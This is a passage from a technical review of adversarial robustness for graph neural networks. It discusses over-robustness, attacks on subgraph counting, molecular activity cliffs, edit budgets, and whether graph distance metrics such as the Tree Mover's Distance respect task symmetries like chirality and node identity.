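The Bayes class is also only the most probable class given the visible graph, which may differ from the node's true class. If a fraudster befriends many honest customers, the Bayes classifier will eventually label the account honest, though its owner is still a fraudster. A network that keeps predicting "fraudster" would count as over-robust even though it is correct. If a hacker takes over an honest account and links it to fraudulent ones, the true class has changed, and keeping the old prediction is a mistake. Gosch and colleagues have such hijacked accounts in mind. Molecules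 are a clearer case because their structure determines their properties.

### Why robustness and accuracy can coexist

Many researchers expect robustness to cost accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove that for a newly added node it need not, if robustness takes the change of class into account. They minimise

standard error + λ · (λ₁ · adversarial error + λ₂ · over-robust error),

where the last two terms are the probabilities that the perturbation set of a random new node contains an adversarial example or an over-robust one, and the weights are not negative.

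Suppose f is the Bayes classifier itself. Its predictions always match the reference, so both robustness terms are zero, and by definition it has the lowest possible standard error. That error is therefore the minimum of the whole sum. Any other classifier that reaches this minimum must also have the lowest standard error, so it is also a Bayes classifier. This holds for every λ.

The result follows almost directly from measuring robustness against the best classifier, but it shows where the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from. The conventional definition requires f to keep its prediction on the whole perturbation set, including graphs for which another class has become more probable, and that can reduce accuracy. The proof assumes that the available classifiers include a Bayes classifier. Whether common graph networks include one is an open question, and the networks in this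 study were not given the known classes of other nodes, which the Bayes classifier uses.

All of this evidence concerns single nodes. The two definitions and the proof also apply to whole graphs, since they don't depend on what is being classified. The percentages don't carry over, because a node's class in this model depends on a few edges, while a graph's class may depend on one bond or on the density of the whole graph.

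### Counting subgraphs after every edit

A similar test works for whole graphs if a program can compute the correct answer. For example, the attacks on connected components described earlier allowed only flips that left the number of components unchanged. Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, went further and recomputed the answer after each edit. Their networks had to count a small pattern, such as a triangle, in graphs with 30 nodes and roughly 70 edges.

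Flipping the pair i–j can only affect copies of the pattern that contain both nodes. These copies all lie within d steps of i, where d is the largest distance between two nodes of the pattern. The new count is therefore the old count, plus the copies in this neighbourhood after the flip, minus the copies there before it. An attack succeeds if the network's rounded count is right on the clean graph but wrong on the edited one, and the network's error more than doubles.

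Message-passing networks cannot count triangles in general. For example, they cannot tell a six-node cycle from two separate triangles if all nodes have the same features. Campi and colleagues therefore tested two more powerful designs, PPGN and I²-GNN, which can in theory count all patterns of three and four nodes, respectively. On clean graphs, I²-GNN miscounted triangles by 0.007 on average, PPGN by 0.014, and a Graph Isomorphism Network, which uses message passing, by 2.6. For four-node cycles, the average errors were 0.25, 0.23 and 6.3, respectively.

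The attacker could change up to 25% of the average number of edges, counting each edge once. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over the range of budgets.

| Permitted edits | Network | Triangles | Four-node cycles | Four-node cycles with one diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | PPGN | 18 | 95 | 95 |
| Any | I²-GNN | 20 | 88 | 72 |
| The count stays the same | PPGN | 9 | 92 | 93 |
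| The count stays the same | I²-GNN | 0 | 76 | 41 |
| The same copies remain | PPGN | 9 | 85 | 90 |
| The same copies remain | I²-GNN | 0 | 66 | 38 |

When edits could change the correct count, many of I²-GNN's errors occurred because its prediction did not change accordingly. When attacks were restricted to edits that preserved the count, its errors on triangles disappeared, but most of its errors on four-node cycles remained. Those remaining errors are adversarial examples in the strict sense, and they occur on a task that the network can in theory solve. The comparison is not exact, because the restricted attacks used a more thorough search.

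Unfamiliar inputs explain part of the failure. The graphs produced by successful attacks tended to have more edges than the clean ones. In a separate test on ten-node graphs, I²-GNN's average error in counting triangles rose from 0.003 to 3.25 (about 4% of the true count) when the edge probability increased from 0.3 to 0.8.

The study also shows how often a single edit keeps the true class. In a 30-node graph, an average of 205 of the 435 node pairs (47%) can be flipped individually without changing the number of triangles. The share is 20% for four-node cycles and below 1% for four-node paths. A perturbation set of radius 1 can therefore satisfy the assumption almost completely or hardly at all, depending on the task. Exact counts are an extreme case, since many edits that change the count would not change a class such as "more than ten triangles".

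### Activity cliffs

Two molecules with very similar structures can have very different potency against the same biological target. Such a pair is called an activity cliff. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) introduces MoleculeACE, a benchmark that uses laboratory data on 30 targets to test how well machine learning handles these pairs. A pair counts as a cliff if the molecules differ at least tenfold in potency and are more than 90% similar in their substructures, their cores, or the text strings that encode them.

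*Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023), which revises the original figures after a software error, reports that between 9% and 54% of the molecules belong to at least one cliff, depending on the target. These shares do not show how many edits separate the molecules in a cliff, because 90% similarity can correspond to different numbers of edits. But some cliffs take only one edit. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026), in *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, note that replacing a single atom can change a molecule's binding strength by a factor of 10, 100 or even 1,000. Such a replacement changes one node's features and no edges, so a budget for edge changes alone does not cover it, while a feature budget may allow it.

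Cliffs make it impossible to choose one edit radius for all molecules. Suppose two molecules belong to different classes, "potent" and "weak", and their edit distance is at most 2ε. Edits happen one at a time, so some graph lies within ε of both. A classifier that is correct and robust at radius ε on both molecules would have to give that graph two classes. For example, moving a group of atoms from one carbon to another takes two edits, deleting one bond and inserting another. If the group's position decides the class, even a radius of 1 is too large, because the graph with the group detached is one edit away from both molecules. Another molecule may keep its class through many edits, so a radius small enough for this pair would be needlessly small for that molecule. A cliff doesn't cause this conflict if both molecules are potent enough to share a class.

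The same problem affects Lipschitz bounds. If one edit changes potency a thousandfold, its base-10 logarithm changes by 3, so an accurate predictor of that logarithm must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 3 per edit. A smaller constant would give larger certified radii but wrong predictions at the cliff.

All 24 methods that van Tilborg and colleagues tested struggled with activity cliffs, with typical errors on cliff molecules of 0.58 to 1.74 log units, or factors of about 4 to 55. Graph networks did worse on average than a support vector machine that used a fixed list of substructures. Surendran and Miranda-Quintana blame message passing, which dilutes a one-atom difference by mixing each atom's vector with those of the shared structure around it. These failures resemble over-robustness, although neither study measured them as such.

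Surendran and Miranda-Quintana tried training losses that push the vectors of similar molecules apart when their potencies differ. The vectors separated better, but the predictions improved only slightly and not on every dataset. *GraphCliff* (2025), which controls how far information spreads from each atom, reports lower errors on cliffs than other learned representations across the 30 datasets. Adversarial training, by contrast, teaches a network to give similar graphs the same answer, so it could make the network less accurate on molecules near a cliff.

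### Ten edits in a molecule with twenty bonds

Studies on MUTAG nevertheless use budgets of around ten edits. Jin and colleagues trained and tested with up to ten changed edges. Wan and colleagues' formula, 0.03n² flips, gives almost ten for a molecule with 18 atoms. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 45% on MUTAG for up to ten added or deleted edges, well below the 66% from always predicting the more common class.

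How large a change ten edits make depends on how the study counts edges. *A Structural Feature-Based Approach for Comprehensive Graph Classification* (2024) reports that MUTAG molecules have 17.93 atoms and 19.79 bonds on average. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) lists 39.59 edges because it counts each bond in both directions. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph methods in chemistry, gives 26 atoms and 27.9 bonds, probably because it includes hydrogen atoms.

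Budgets also differ in what they count. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) limits the number of changed matrix entries. Each bond occupies two entries, so a budget of ten allows only five changed bonds, a quarter of those in the average molecule. The budgets above count each bond once, so ten edits would change half of the bonds.

A connected molecule with 18 atoms needs at least 17 bonds. If it has 20, an attacker can delete at most three without disconnecting it, and deleting ten leaves at least eight pieces. We have no reason to expect these pieces to share the original molecule's effect on bacteria. By the argument about cliffs, a radius of ten would also require any two molecules with the same atoms but different classes to be more than 20 edits apart.

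Ten edits affect 14% of the edges in an average PROTEINS graph and less than 2% in an average graph from the Reddit dataset that Wan and colleagues attacked. Setting the budget as a percentage of edges would make it easier to compare across datasets, but it would not ensure that a graph keeps its true class. For a molecule with 20 bonds, a 5% budget still allows a change to one bond, which can be enough to change whether the molecule is toxic.

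### Smaller radii and task-specific costs

A smaller radius reduces the problem. In the random-graph model at K = 1, the share of affected nodes falls from 66.6% with four changes to 9.1% with one. Shrinking the radius cannot remove the problem where one edit is enough to change the true class, and it excludes larger changes that keep the class. A small radius is still useful for modelling data errors, such as one wrongly recorded bond, because the question is then whether the prediction depends on that record. If the true class also depends on it, a change in the prediction is a useful warning.

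Giving insertions and deletions different costs can make the distance fit the task better. Schuchardt and colleagues tested certificates that allow this on both node and graph classification. On PROTEINS, a graph-classification dataset, certified accuracy was 61.2% when deletions cost four times as much as insertions and 55.6% when the costs were reversed, at the same budget. In the node-classification tests, the cost of deletions made little difference. The right costs therefore vary with the task or the model, but certified accuracy cannot determine them, because raising any cost shrinks the perturbation set and makes certification easier.

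Two edit weights also cannot distinguish a bond that determines toxicity from one that does not affect it. Giving each bond its own edit weight would require knowing beforehand which parts of the molecule determine the class, as structure-aware noise does. Deriving these edit weights from a trained classifier would reproduce the classifier's mistakes. The distance between two graphs of different classes can even be zero, if the distance ignores a transformation that changes the class.

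### Valid edits and attacker effort

Another option is to allow only edits that produce a chemically valid molecule. This removes graphs that have no true class, such as one with an impossible bond. It also resolves the conflict at radius 1 in the example of the moved group, if the graph with the group detached counts as invalid. But at radius 2, the perturbation set still contains the other molecule, which is valid and belongs to a different class.

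A perturbation that produces a valid molecule is realistic, but it can still change the molecule's class. Matched molecular pairs are pairs of real compounds that differ at only one site. *Interpretation of Ligand-Based Activity Cliff Prediction Models* describes activity cliffs formed by such pairs, in which potency generally differs more than a hundredfold. When van Tilborg and colleagues tried matched pairs as their criterion for similarity, they found almost twice as many molecules on cliffs.

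A threat model can also describe what an attacker can do, without assuming that the true class stays the same. Wan and colleagues reason this way about queries, which cost money, take time and raise the risk of detection. Edits could be limited in similar ways, for example by the number of accounts a fraudster can open or the blocks of code a malware author can add. The perturbation set then contains every graph the attacker can produce within these limits, whatever its class.

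When an edit can change the true class, a robust classifier should be correct on every reachable graph, f(G′) = c(G′), instead of giving the same answer on all of them. Wan and colleagues still use the clean graph's class as the right answer for the edited graph in their attack. For malware the two conditions are nearly the same, because an edit that stops the program from doing harm also defeats the attacker's purpose. For molecules they can differ after a single edit, and checking correctness requires a laboratory measurement or a trusted model of the chemistry. Existing certificates prove only that the prediction stays the same.

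## Whether the metric's symmetries are the task's symmetries

Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph is connected. A six-node cycle and a pair of disjoint triangles then belong to different classes, but the Tree Mover's Distance between them is zero. Shrinking the radius cannot exclude the triangles, because even a perturbation set of radius 0 around the cycle contains them.

A distance can get a task's symmetries wrong in two ways. It has a missing symmetry if a transformation never changes the true class but the distance puts the transformed input far from the original. Counting changed edges under a fixed node numbering does this in most graph classification tasks. A distance has a false symmetry if it assigns zero distance to two inputs of different classes, as the Tree Mover's Distance does here.

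If the metric lacks one of the task's symmetries, the perturbation set leaves out equivalent copies of an input, and a certificate covers less than it should. An invariant classifier makes up for this because it gives all the copies the same prediction. If the metric has a symmetry that the task lacks, some inputs with different correct classes are at distance 0. Any classifier that is robust at radius 0 gives both inputs in such a pair the same class, so it is wrong about one of them. The same is true of any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant under the metric.

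### The smallest possible error under a false symmetry

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate, before training, the lowest possible error rate of a classifier that is invariant under a group of transformations that may not fit the task. Such a classifier gives the same answer to all inputs that the group connects, so at best it picks the most common class among them and misclassifies the rest. Adding up these errors over all sets of connected inputs gives a lower bound on the error rate, which some invariant function attains. In one of the paper's examples, a transformation links two inputs of different classes that make up 40% and 30% of the data, so the error is at least 30%.

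The argument requires only that the classifier be constant on each set of connected inputs, so it also applies to inputs at distance zero under a pseudometric. For example, the Tree Mover's Distance between a six-node cycle and a pair of triangles is zero when all nodes have the same features, so a classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant under that distance gives both graphs the same label. If each graph makes up half the data, the classifier has 50% accuracy at deciding connectedness.

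A test set can fail to reveal this problem if the symmetry is what Wang and colleagues call extrinsic, meaning that it turns inputs that occur in the data into inputs that do not. If a dataset contains cycles but no pairs of triangles, this symmetry would cause no errors on it, but an attacker could still submit a pair of triangles.

### Should the distance fit the model or the task?

Chuang and Jegelka write that an ideal metric for studying perturbations has the same invariances as the model, so it should not separate graphs that the model cannot tell apart. Schuchardt and colleagues instead use the symmetries of the task, whatever symmetries the model has. In their example, a rotation-invariant distance between images may suit outlining cell nuclei but not reading handwritten digits, because the distance could not distinguish a 6 from a 9.

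These positions serve different purposes. Chuang and Jegelka want to predict how far a network's output can move, and a distance that separates graphs the network treats alike makes those predictions looser than necessary. For example, the operator bound allowed a large change between the triangles and the cycle when the true change was zero. Schuchardt and colleagues want to decide which changes in output count as failures. A distance with the same invariances as the model is unsuitable for this because it hides every mistake those invariances cause.

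A certificate can take its perturbation set from the task and use a model-based distance to bound how much the output changes within that set. In the earlier example of a two-layer summing network, the cycle had a score of 54 and a margin of 24. Deleting one edge gives a Tree Mover's Distance of 10, and deleting a second adds at most 10 more. The score therefore falls by at most 20, which is less than the margin, so no two edge deletions can change the prediction.

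Experiments with model-based distances do not always test whether the distance fits the task. *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs* compares such a distance with the outputs of randomly initialised networks on MUTAG and PROTEINS, so its results are about the architecture, not the classes. *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) comes closer to the task by classifying each test graph according to its nearest training graph. Its two distances were competitive with an earlier distance based on the 1-WL test, but average accuracy can be high even if a few pairs of graphs from different classes are at distance zero.

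A distance can also match the task too closely. Negishi and colleagues define a functional distance for classification, which is 0 for two graphs of the same class and 1 otherwise. It has no missing or false symmetries, but it would be useless as a threat model because any radius below 1 lets the attacker substitute any graph of the same class, and computing the distance requires already knowing the classes. A practical distance therefore starts from a measure of change, such as the number of edits, and adds only the symmetries known in advance.

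### The distances compared on connectedness

The table compares the six-node cycle with a renumbered copy of itself, with the path left after deleting one edge, and with the two triangles. All nodes have the same feature. The copy and the path are connected graphs, but the two triangles are not connected to each other.

| Distance from the six-node cycle | Copy with nodes 1 and 2 swapped | Six-node path | Two triangles |
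|---|---|---|---|
| Changed edges, fixed numbering | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Graph edit distance | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Orthogonal Gromov-Wasserstein, resistance distance | 0 | 2.12 | infinite |
| Tree Mover's Distance, depth 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Spectral norm, best renumbering | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cut distance | 0 | 0.056 | 0.019 to 0.056 |

Counting changed edges lacks one of the task's symmetries, since it puts the copy as far away as the triangles. The Tree Mover's Distance has a false symmetry because it puts the disconnected triangles at distance zero. It also puts the connected path far away, which is the wrong order for this task. The cut distance separates all three graphs, but any radius that includes the path also includes the triangles.

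The transport distance fits this task best because it places every disconnected graph infinitely far from every connected one, so no finite budget lets the attacker change the true class. Edit distance has the right symmetry but still needs a suitable radius, because deleting one edge disconnects the path.

Which distance is better depends on the task. If the classifier must decide whether every node has exactly two neighbours, the cycle and the triangles belong to the same class and the path does not. The Tree Mover's Distance then ranks them correctly, while the transport distance excludes exchanging the cycle and the triangles, even though this does not change the class.

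The 1-WL test also cannot distinguish some molecules, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. Decalin has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Bahi notes that such pairs have motivated networks that count rings and other substructures.

### Mirror-image molecules

Some molecules have two mirror-image forms that no rotation can turn into each other. Chemists call the two forms enantiomers and the property chirality. A typical cause is a carbon atom with four different groups attached. Dumitrescu, Korpela and colleagues (2024), in *Field-based Molecule Generation*, report that about 27% of the molecules in GEOM, a popular dataset of drug-like molecules, contain such an atom.

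Both forms have the same atoms and bonds, so their adjacency matrices and ordinary feature matrices are identical. Every distance between them in the table is therefore zero, including the count of changed edges. The fault lies in the graph representation, which does not record how the two forms differ.

Whether this matters depends on the task, as thalidomide shows. Mori, Ito and colleagues (2018), in *Structural basis of thalidomide enantiomer binding to cereblon*, compared the drug's two mirror-image forms, S and R. The S form bound about ten times more strongly to cereblon, the protein through which the drug acts, and damaged zebrafish fins more. Reflection is therefore a false symmetry for the task "binds strongly to cereblon".

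For the task "causes birth defects when a patient takes it", reflection may be a true symmetry. Mori and colleagues point out that the two forms can turn into each other under conditions like those in the body, and that earlier work found that the R form, too, harmed rabbit embryos. To keep the forms apart in their experiments, they slowed the conversion by replacing one hydrogen atom with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen.

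Adding the positions of the atoms helps only if the distance and the model treat reflections correctly. A reflection matrix R preserves lengths, so

‖R(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for all atoms i and j.

Dumitrescu and colleagues conclude that a network whose only geometric inputs are distances between atoms cannot distinguish mirror images. Designers often choose such inputs to make the network invariant to rotation, but this also makes it invariant to reflection.

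Definitions of equivalence for geometric graphs, whose nodes have positions in space, differ on whether to allow reflections. Sverdlov treats two geometric graphs as equivalent if renumbering the nodes and applying a rigid motion, possibly including a reflection, turns one into the other. The registration distance of Schuchardt and colleagues does not allow reflections. For example, consider a molecule with four different groups at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, each at distance 1 from the central atom. Its mirror image is at distance 0 if reflections are allowed. If only rotations and shifts are allowed and each group must match itself, the smallest distance, measured as the root of the summed squared displacements, is √(16/3), or about 2.31.

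If the distance between a molecule and its mirror image is positive, a small enough radius excludes the mirror image from the perturbation set. Schuchardt and colleagues certified predictions of molecular forces for perturbations of at most 2 femtometres, far less than the length of a bond. If the metric assigned reflections a distance of zero, the perturbation set would include the mirror image even at this radius.

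Changing the architecture may not be enough. According to *Boltzmann-Expected Molecular Design with Decoupled Annealing Flows* (2026), a generative model whose architecture can distinguish mirror images may still learn to treat them alike from its training data. Conversely, *Chi-Geometry* (2025) describes a network that predicted the handedness of molecules with well over 50% accuracy even though its representations of both mirror-image forms were identical. Such a network would score exactly 50% on a test set that contains both forms of every molecule equally often, so the higher accuracy must come from other patterns in the data. It would disappear if an attacker submitted the mirror images.

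A simple fix for a classifier that uses only the bond graph is to record the handedness of each centre as a node feature. The two forms then differ in at least one feature, and the threat model can assign a weight to changing it.

### When nodes have fixed identities

Even renumbering the nodes may not be a symmetry of the task. In a brain network, each node is a region and each edge is a connection between two regions. If a disease affects the connections of one region, a classifier has to distinguish that region's node from the others. The same is true of a power grid, where a hospital and a warehouse are not interchangeable.

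Researchers who compare networks distinguish known from unknown node correspondence, and the review *Brain network similarity* classifies distances this way. *Statistics of High-Throughput Characterization of Microbial Interactions* (2022) explains that comparisons with known correspondence test whether two networks describe similar relationships among the same nodes, while those with unknown correspondence test whether the relationships are analogous. Only the first kind makes sense for checking an estimated network of microbes against the true one, because the second would count an estimate as perfect even if its only error was to swap two species throughout.

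*Comparing methods for comparing networks* requires, at minimum, that a distance approach zero as two networks approach isomorphism. This requirement suits molecules but would impose a false symmetry on comparisons of microbial networks. *Models of similarity in complex networks* warns that distances based on graph statistics can compare any two graphs but perform poorly when node identities matter.

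The right symmetry depends on how the graphs were built as well as what they represent. *Comparison of Brain Networks with Unknown Correspondences* (Ktena, Parisot and colleagues, 2016) studied brain networks built from different subdivisions of the brain, so that node 5 in one network had no fixed counterpart in another. It used graph edit distance to find a matching, and tested this on 30 unrelated people and 40 pairs of twins. Related people had more similar networks than unrelated people. If the networks shared a subdivision, allowing any region to match any other would discard useful information.

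### Renumbering a record and exchanging two nodes

In a grid where a power station is connected to a hospital and a factory, listing the hospital first in the file changes the matrices but not the grid. Swapping the positions of the station and the hospital, so that the lines run from the hospital to the station and the factory, creates a different grid. If the file contains only an adjacency matrix A, both operations replace A with PAPᵀ, and the two cannot be distinguished from the result.

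Huang, Levie and Villar (2023), in *Approximately Equivariant Graph Networks*, distinguish passive symmetries, which change only how an object is recorded, from active symmetries, which change the object itself and have a predictable effect on the output. In the tasks they study, the graph is fixed and only the node features vary, so an active transformation replaces X with PX and leaves A unchanged. Their example is a human skeleton with joints as nodes. Swapping the features of the left and right joints turns a left-handed person into a right-handed one. The swap should change the output of a handedness classifier but not the output of a classifier that recognises walking.

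Adding identities as node features distinguishes renumbering the nodes from exchanging their roles. Suppose the matrix X records which node is the station, which is the hospital and which is the factory. Renumbering moves these entries along with the nodes, so an invariant classifier gives the same output. Exchanging the roles changes which named nodes have a line between them, and the classifier can detect this.

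Edit distance can use the same features by adding a penalty for matching nodes with different identities. If this penalty is high enough, the best matching pairs each node with the node of the same identity, and the distance counts changed edges between named nodes. This count does not depend on the order in which the file lists the nodes, as the raw matrix count does, and it does not treat nodes with different identities as interchangeable, as plain edit distance does.

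Chuang and Jegelka note that extra node features also help the Tree Mover's Distance separate more graphs. If we name the six nodes of the cycle and of the triangles 1 to 6, and set the distance between any two different names to 1, the Tree Mover's Distance between the two graphs at depth 2 with weight 1 is 4 instead of 0. This is because nodes 1, 3, 4 and 6 each have one different neighbour in the two graphs. A message-passing network that takes the names as input can also tell the graphs apart.

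The identities must be facts about the nodes, such as account numbers or the names of brain regions. If a programmer identifies a molecule's atoms by their positions in the file, the classifier depends on the numbering again.

### Approximate symmetries

Some exchanges are nearly harmless. Two neighbouring traffic sensors on the same road may record almost the same speeds, so swapping their readings barely changes a traffic forecast, but swapping readings between sensors at opposite ends of a city may change it a lot.

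Huang and colleagues formalise this for tasks on a fixed graph. The graph's exact symmetries are its automorphisms, the permutations P with PA = AP. Large real graphs usually have only the identity, so Huang and colleagues group the nodes into clusters and replace the graph with a coarser one that is close in cut distance. The approximate symmetries are the permutations within clusters, combined with exchanges of clusters that play the same role in the coarser graph. The true function is approximately equivariant if averaging it over these permutations changes it only slightly, and the change vanishes as the coarser graph approaches the original.

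More symmetry gives a model fewer free parameters, which reduces errors from limited training data, but it also prevents the model from representing differences between nodes it treats as interchangeable. In a Los Angeles traffic forecast, a model with two clusters of sensors had an average error of 3.092, compared with 3.106 when all sensors were treated the same and 3.174 with nine clusters. The two-cluster model's advantage over treating all sensors the same is about the size of the spread between runs.

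The evidence from human poses is clearer. The task was to reconstruct the three-dimensional positions of 16 joints from their positions in an image. The skeleton's exact symmetries swap the two arms or the two legs, and a model that respected them had an average error of 42.2 millimetres per joint. Sharing weights across all joints gave an error of 42.6 millimetres, and a relaxed form of sharing with separate weights for each joint gave 39.9, so the graph's exact symmetry was not the best choice for prediction.

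These experiments measure average error and include no attacks. A symmetry that helps a model learn may still be too inaccurate for a distance that treats it as free, because an attacker can choose the exchange that does the most damage. One solution is to charge for each transformation:

d_c(x, x′) = min over g of [ d(x, g·x′) + c(g) ].

The function c(g) is the penalty for transformation g. Setting c(g) = 0 for every g gives the action-induced distance, and setting it to infinity for every g except the identity gives back d. The distance d_c satisfies the triangle inequality if the transformations preserve d, each transformation has the same penalty as its inverse, and the penalty for combining two transformations is at most the sum of their penalties. In the traffic example, swapping two neighbouring sensors could have a small penalty and swapping distant ones a large penalty.

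### Different inputs with matching activations

A trained network can be invariant to more changes in its input than its architecture requires. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for such invariances with a method from research on vision and hearing. They built metamers, which are artificial inputs that produce nearly the same internal activations as real ones. To make each metamer, they kept all the edges of a graph, replaced its node features with random ones, and adjusted these by gradient descent until the activations in the network's first layer matched those for the original graph.

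The experiments covered six architectures on five node-classification datasets. For a graph convolutional network on the citation network Cora, the cosine similarity between the new and original features was 11%, but 96% of the nodes kept their predicted class. For a Graph Isomorphism Network on Squirrel, a network of web pages, the figures were 2% and 91%. Networks that learn how much weight to give each neighbour had less extreme metamers, with a cosine similarity of about 42% on the citation network PubMed.

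Counting dimensions partly explains the effect. If a layer takes d input features but its output responds to only r independent directions, the input can vary locally along the other d − r directions without changing the output. Wider layers and adversarial training both reduced the effect.

A distance based on these activations would be almost zero between a real graph and its metamer, although their features have little in common. The task may share this symmetry. Nobody knows the true classes of nodes with artificial features, and low cosine similarity does not show that the class has changed. Networks retrained on PubMed metamers classified the original test data with 71% to 78% accuracy, compared with 76% to 78% for ordinary training, so the metamers seem to preserve much of the information about the class.

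The results for edges were different, although the abstract describes metamers that also differ significantly in structure. For the two architectures tested, the search produced graphs with nearly 100% structural similarity, and only about 80% of the nodes kept their predicted class. Xu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that structure metamers do not exist for these models. That is too strong as a general statement, because the cycle and the triangles give identical activations in any message-passing network when all features are equal. The paper's similarity score comes from the 1-WL test, starting from node degrees, so it would also rate the cycle and the triangles as identical and cannot measure the structural differences that message-passing networks are most likely to miss.

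### Choosing a distance for a task

A designer can check the symmetries before choosing any numbers.

1. **List the transformations that are known to keep the class.** For molecules, these include renumbering the atoms and, if the input has coordinates, rotating and shifting the molecule. Reflection belongs on the list only if both mirror forms always have the same class. For brain networks with a common subdivision, renumbering belongs on the list only if the names of the regions move with the nodes.

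2. **Apply each transformation to some inputs and compute the distance.** If the result is not zero, the distance has a missing symmetry. Minimising over the transformations removes it.

3. **Look for pairs of different classes at distance zero.** Good candidates are mirror images, graphs with exchanged node identities, and graphs that the 1-WL test cannot separate. If such a pair exists, the input needs another feature or the task needs another distance. The bound of Wang and colleagues gives the error that would remain otherwise. The classifier needs the same check, because a better distance does not help a network that still cannot tell the pair apart.

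4. **Set the costs of the remaining changes.** Approximate symmetries can have small costs. Some changes keep the class in one direction only. Inserting an edge never disconnects a connected graph, but deleting one may, so for connected graphs insertions can be cheap while deletions stay expensive.

5. **Set the radius last.** As with activity cliffs, it should be less than half the smallest distance between known inputs of different classes. This is only an upper limit, because a graph outside the dataset may be closer and belong to another class.
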